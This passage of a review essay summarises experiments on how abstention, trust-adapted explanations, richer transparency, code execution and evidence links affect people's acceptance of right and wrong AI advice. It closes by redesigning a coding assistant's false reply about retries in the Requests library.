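An AI that abstains, or declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, gives readers fewer errors to accept. Abstention could also change how people treat the answers they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) measured that effect with 455 people and eight decisions about personal finance. For about half of the participants, the AI declined to advise on two of the first six decisions. These participants had read that it gave advice only when this was likely to help. For the rest, it advised on all eight.

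Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the effect of the adviser's earlier abstentions depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. Among the roughly 30% who rated their own knowledge highest, abstention raised acceptance of the advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts may have found it tiring to compare every recommendation with their own view, and been more willing to listen to an adviser who gave advice less often.

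The experiment used only sound advice, so it doesn't show whether abstention makes people accept more wrong answers. It might, because a developer who has seen an LLM decline to answer some questions may assume that its other answers are reliable. Higher acceptance also wasn't always an improvement, because each decision had two equally good options, and when someone had already chosen one, the AI recommended the other.

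### Adapting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested explanations that changed with how much a participant trusted the assistant at that moment. If the participant's latest trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the next answer came with reasons to believe it. If the rating was above 8, the next answer came with reasons it might be wrong.

In the most realistic of their experiments, a small open model, Llama 3.1, helped people with science questions. When trust was high, people switched to the model's wrong answer in 42.4% of cases with the adapted explanations and 56.4% without them. When trust was low, they rejected its right answers in 44.4% of cases instead of 65.1%. (All these cases began with the person disagreeing with the model.) Across both extremes of trust, the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance added up to 83.5% without the explanations and 68.2% with them. The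 gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers is 100 minus that sum:

**without adapted explanations: 100 − 83.5 = 16.5 points**

**with adapted explanations: 100 − 68.2 = 31.8 points**

So people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least in this sample of 30 people per group. Part of the gain may come from the content of the counterarguments. The program ran each question through the model ten times and could show a counterargument only if at least one run gave the other answer. A counterargument was therefore a sign that the model's answer was uncertain, whereas Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against an answer were not tied to the model's uncertainty.

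Showing counterarguments only to people with high trust worked better than showing them every time. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before deciding reduced over-reliance. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

This would be hard to build into a coding assistant. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, and they reported their trust 30 times, which developers are unlikely to tolerate. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the assistant's record and people's earlier decisions, but the estimates were poor at detecting very high or very low trust. A company could also misuse such estimates by giving sceptical users extra reasons to believe an answer and leaving trusting users alone.

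### Asking people to answer first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Answering first gives people something to compare the AI's answer with. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A company that went by user satisfaction would therefore probably drop those designs.

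Later experiments suggest that answering first may not help much on its own. Students in Jones and colleagues' experiment still gave up most of their right answers, and choosing first made little difference in Buçinca and colleagues' 2025 experiment. Everyone in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* also answered first. On the logic questions, their accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after the advice, but it would have reached 62.1% if they had always kept the better of the two answers.

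Small payments for accuracy made some participants more careful with wrong advice, but most developers already want their code to work. Asking developers to answer before they see the LLM's answer can mean asking them to write the code they wanted from it. It may be more practical to use what they have already written. The developer with the retry loop, for example, has in effect already answered the question, and the assistant has access to the loop.

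### Showing more of how the AI reached its answer

A common proposal is to show people more of the basis for an answer so that they can notice weak points. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* by having 240 people in Germany and Austria judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from the photographs alone, from the written specifications alone, and from both together. Participants received the combined assessment as advice, which was right for 75% of the cars.

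The plainest display showed only the combined verdict. The richest added the two separate verdicts and an explanation for each of the three.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap (points) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| All three verdicts, with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

People with the richest display followed the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. They made more correct decisions because the AI was usually right. Always following its advice would have been correct on 75% of the cars, which is more than either group managed.

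The two acceptance rates show when the richer display would do harm. If a is the share of advice that is right, then:

**change in correct decisions = 9.6a − 8.4(1 − a)**

The net effect of showing people more is zero when the AI's accuracy, a, is about 0.47. If the rates stayed the same, showing people more from an AI less accurate than that would make them worse off.

When the two separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the combined verdict was right equally often in both cases, so people had no good reason to trust it more when the separate verdicts agreed or less when they disagreed. In a real product, disagreement might be a sign that the advice is wrong, and people might learn to use it if they found out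 which verdicts were right. The results for wrong advice rest on only 16 cars.

The result is strong evidence against assuming that more transparency helps, but it covers only one kind. The extra verdicts and explanations described what the AI had concluded but gave people no new facts about the car. Mishra and colleagues suggest that transparency helps when it lets people confirm or reject the answer themselves. The agreement between the retry answer's prose and its code is no more reassuring than the matching verdicts were.

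### Running the code

Running the code gives a developer evidence that doesn't depend on how the answer looks. It is also quick, which matters more as models improve. In the earlier example, a three-minute check was not worthwhile once only 5% of answers were wrong. If the error rate falls to 1%, and a check still catches 80% of errors that would each waste 40 minutes, it saves an average of 19 seconds per answer, so a program that runs the check in two seconds is still worthwhile.

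The evidence that running code or tests improves people's decisions is mostly indirect. In Law and colleagues' study, seeing executed code and its output helped participants tell right claims from wrong ones. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment, everyone could run tests, so it can't show how much the tests helped. It does show that a failed test doesn't ensure a quick fix, since most people's code still didn't pass every test after about nine minutes. Passing tests can also mislead people, as the fix that failed on an edge case shows. In Wen and colleagues' study, students approved many wrong programs that had passed the students' own tests.

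Live values, an editor feature that shows what each variable contains as the program runs, may help with errors that a pass or fail doesn't explain. For example, the faulty assertion about `has_close_elements` skipped pairs of equal numbers. For the list [1, 5, 5], a display of every pair the assertion compared would include 1 and 5 but not 5 and 5, so a programmer could see the omission without first suspecting `i != j`. This is an inference from how the error works, and the programmer would still need to try a list with a repeated number.

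### Linking each claim to a passage

Kim and colleagues found that links to accurate pages reduced acceptance of wrong answers, although people opened few of the links. A more precise design would attach the relevant passage to each claim, so readers don't have to search a whole page. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted such excerpts.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, which splits an LLM's answer to a question about research papers into separate claims, matches them with evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and relevant points that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two LLM-drafted texts of about 300 words to improve them, using PaperTrail for one and a version with ordinary source citations for the other.

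Participants trusted the LLM less with PaperTrail than without it (3.68 versus 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but they kept about as much of its draft. The similarity between the draft and the final text was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, where 1 means no changes. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that they may have been short of time. But similarity is a poor measure of over-reliance, because it doesn't distinguish someone who checked a correct sentence and kept it from someone who never checked it. The comparison version also let people open the source passages, so the experiment tested finer links against coarser ones.

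For API questions, the passage should come from the official documentation for the developer's installed version. Otherwise a correct quotation could support a parameter that version lacks. The program that picks the passage can also make mistakes, and a reader may take a near match for proof. For example, a passage about `max_retries` on the lower-level object could seem to confirm that `requests.get` accepts it.

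### The results side by side

This table gives the figure without the design change first, then the figure with it. Where there are no separate figures for right and wrong answers, it gives the nearest measure. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

| Change | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely edits highlighted in code | Tests passed: 38.3% → 50.0% | – | 9.28 → 8.61 minutes |
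| Improbable tokens highlighted in code | Tests passed: 38.3% → 30.0% | – | 9.28 → 9.58 minutes |
| Improbable words highlighted in advice (logic questions) | Fell | Fell, perhaps by chance | Often longer |
| False statements highlighted | Correct judgements: 78% → 66% | – | – |
| False statements removed | Correct judgements: 78% → 86% | – | – |
| False statements made vague | Correct judgements: 78% → 90% | – | – |
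| Disclaimer (logic questions) | Fell | Rose | One more sentence to read |
| Answer left implicit (logic questions) | Fell | Fell, perhaps by chance | Often longer |
| AI declines some questions | Not tested | Self-rated experts: 38.2% → 53.3%; others: 73.4% → 68.1% | – |
| Explanations adapted to trust | 56.4% → 42.4% when trust is high | 34.9% → 55.6% when trust is low | More to read |
| Pause when trust is high | Fell | – | 10 seconds |
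| Separate verdicts and explanations | 56.2% → 64.6% | 67.8% → 77.4% | – |
| Claims linked to evidence | Similarity to AI draft: 0.73 → 0.75 | – | – |

The rows are not ranked, because they differ in the tasks, the accuracy of the AI and the cases counted. Only the coding experiment provides times that a designer could weigh against its other results.

### Redesigning the retry answer

The assistant has not detected that the claims about automatic retries and `max_retries` are false, so a redesign must first have it check them or help the developer check them.

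The assistant should run the suggested line with the installed version of Requests before showing it. Python stops with an error that names `max_retries` as an unexpected argument. The assistant should then treat the error as a reason to doubt the whole reply. Experiments indirectly support showing people the results of code, but this second step is an inference. Many coding assistants would just delete the parameter. The code would then run, and the developer would lose the only visible sign that something was wrong, while the sentence "retries are built in" stayed on the screen.

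Next, it should test the claim that matters, which is about what happens when a connection fails. This short program starts a local server that hangs up on every caller, and counts the calls:

```python
import socket, threading, requests

server = socket.create_server(("127.0.0.1", 0))
attempts = 0

def hang_up():
    global attempts
    while True:
        connection, _ = server.accept()
        attempts += 1
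        connection.close()

threading.Thread(target=hang_up, daemon=True).start()
try:
    requests.get(f"http://127.0.0.1:{server.getsockname()[1]}")
except requests.ConnectionError:
    print("attempts:", attempts)
```

The test prints `attempts: 1`. If retries were built in, the number would be higher. Showing the live count is safer than showing a green tick, because a model that wrongly describes retries as automatic might write a test that passes for the wrong reason. This is also an inference, and the test covers only one kind of connection failure.

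The third step is to search the documentation for a passage relevant to each claim. The entry for `HTTPAdapter`, the lower-level object that does have a `max_retries` setting, includes the sentence "By default, Requests does not retry failed connections." The assistant should print that sentence beside the claim, with the version number and the name of the object. Kim and colleagues' results support linking to accurate sources. Printing the passage so that nobody has to click is a reasonable extension, but the PaperTrail experiment suggests that people may become more wary without changing what they do.

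Both checks now contradict the reply, so the assistant should replace it. Leaving the false sentence in place with an orange highlight would be worse. Do and Geyer's experiment gives some support for this, although people had identified the false statements it used. If the checks had been inconclusive, the assistant could have declined to answer or expressed uncertainty in the first person, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment.

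The new reply might read:

> Your loop is worth keeping because `requests.get` makes one attempt and raises an error if it fails. In a test on your installed version, the server dropped the connection and `get` made one attempt. According to the Requests documentation for `HTTPAdapter`, "By default, Requests does not retry failed connections."

The reply begins with the developer's own loop because deleting it was the harmful step. This choice is an inference, because experiments in which people answered before seeing the AI's answer had mixed results, and none used a person's existing code as the first answer. The reply omits a confidence label and an account of the model's reasoning. Warren and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to omit the label, and Mishra and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to omit the reasoning, although neither involved programmers.

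Nobody has tested this combination. A fair study would include questions that the LLM answered correctly, because a badly chosen passage or a faulty test could also lead a developer to reject a right answer. It would record the developer's code before and after the reply and the time spent on each question, including the wait for the checks to run.
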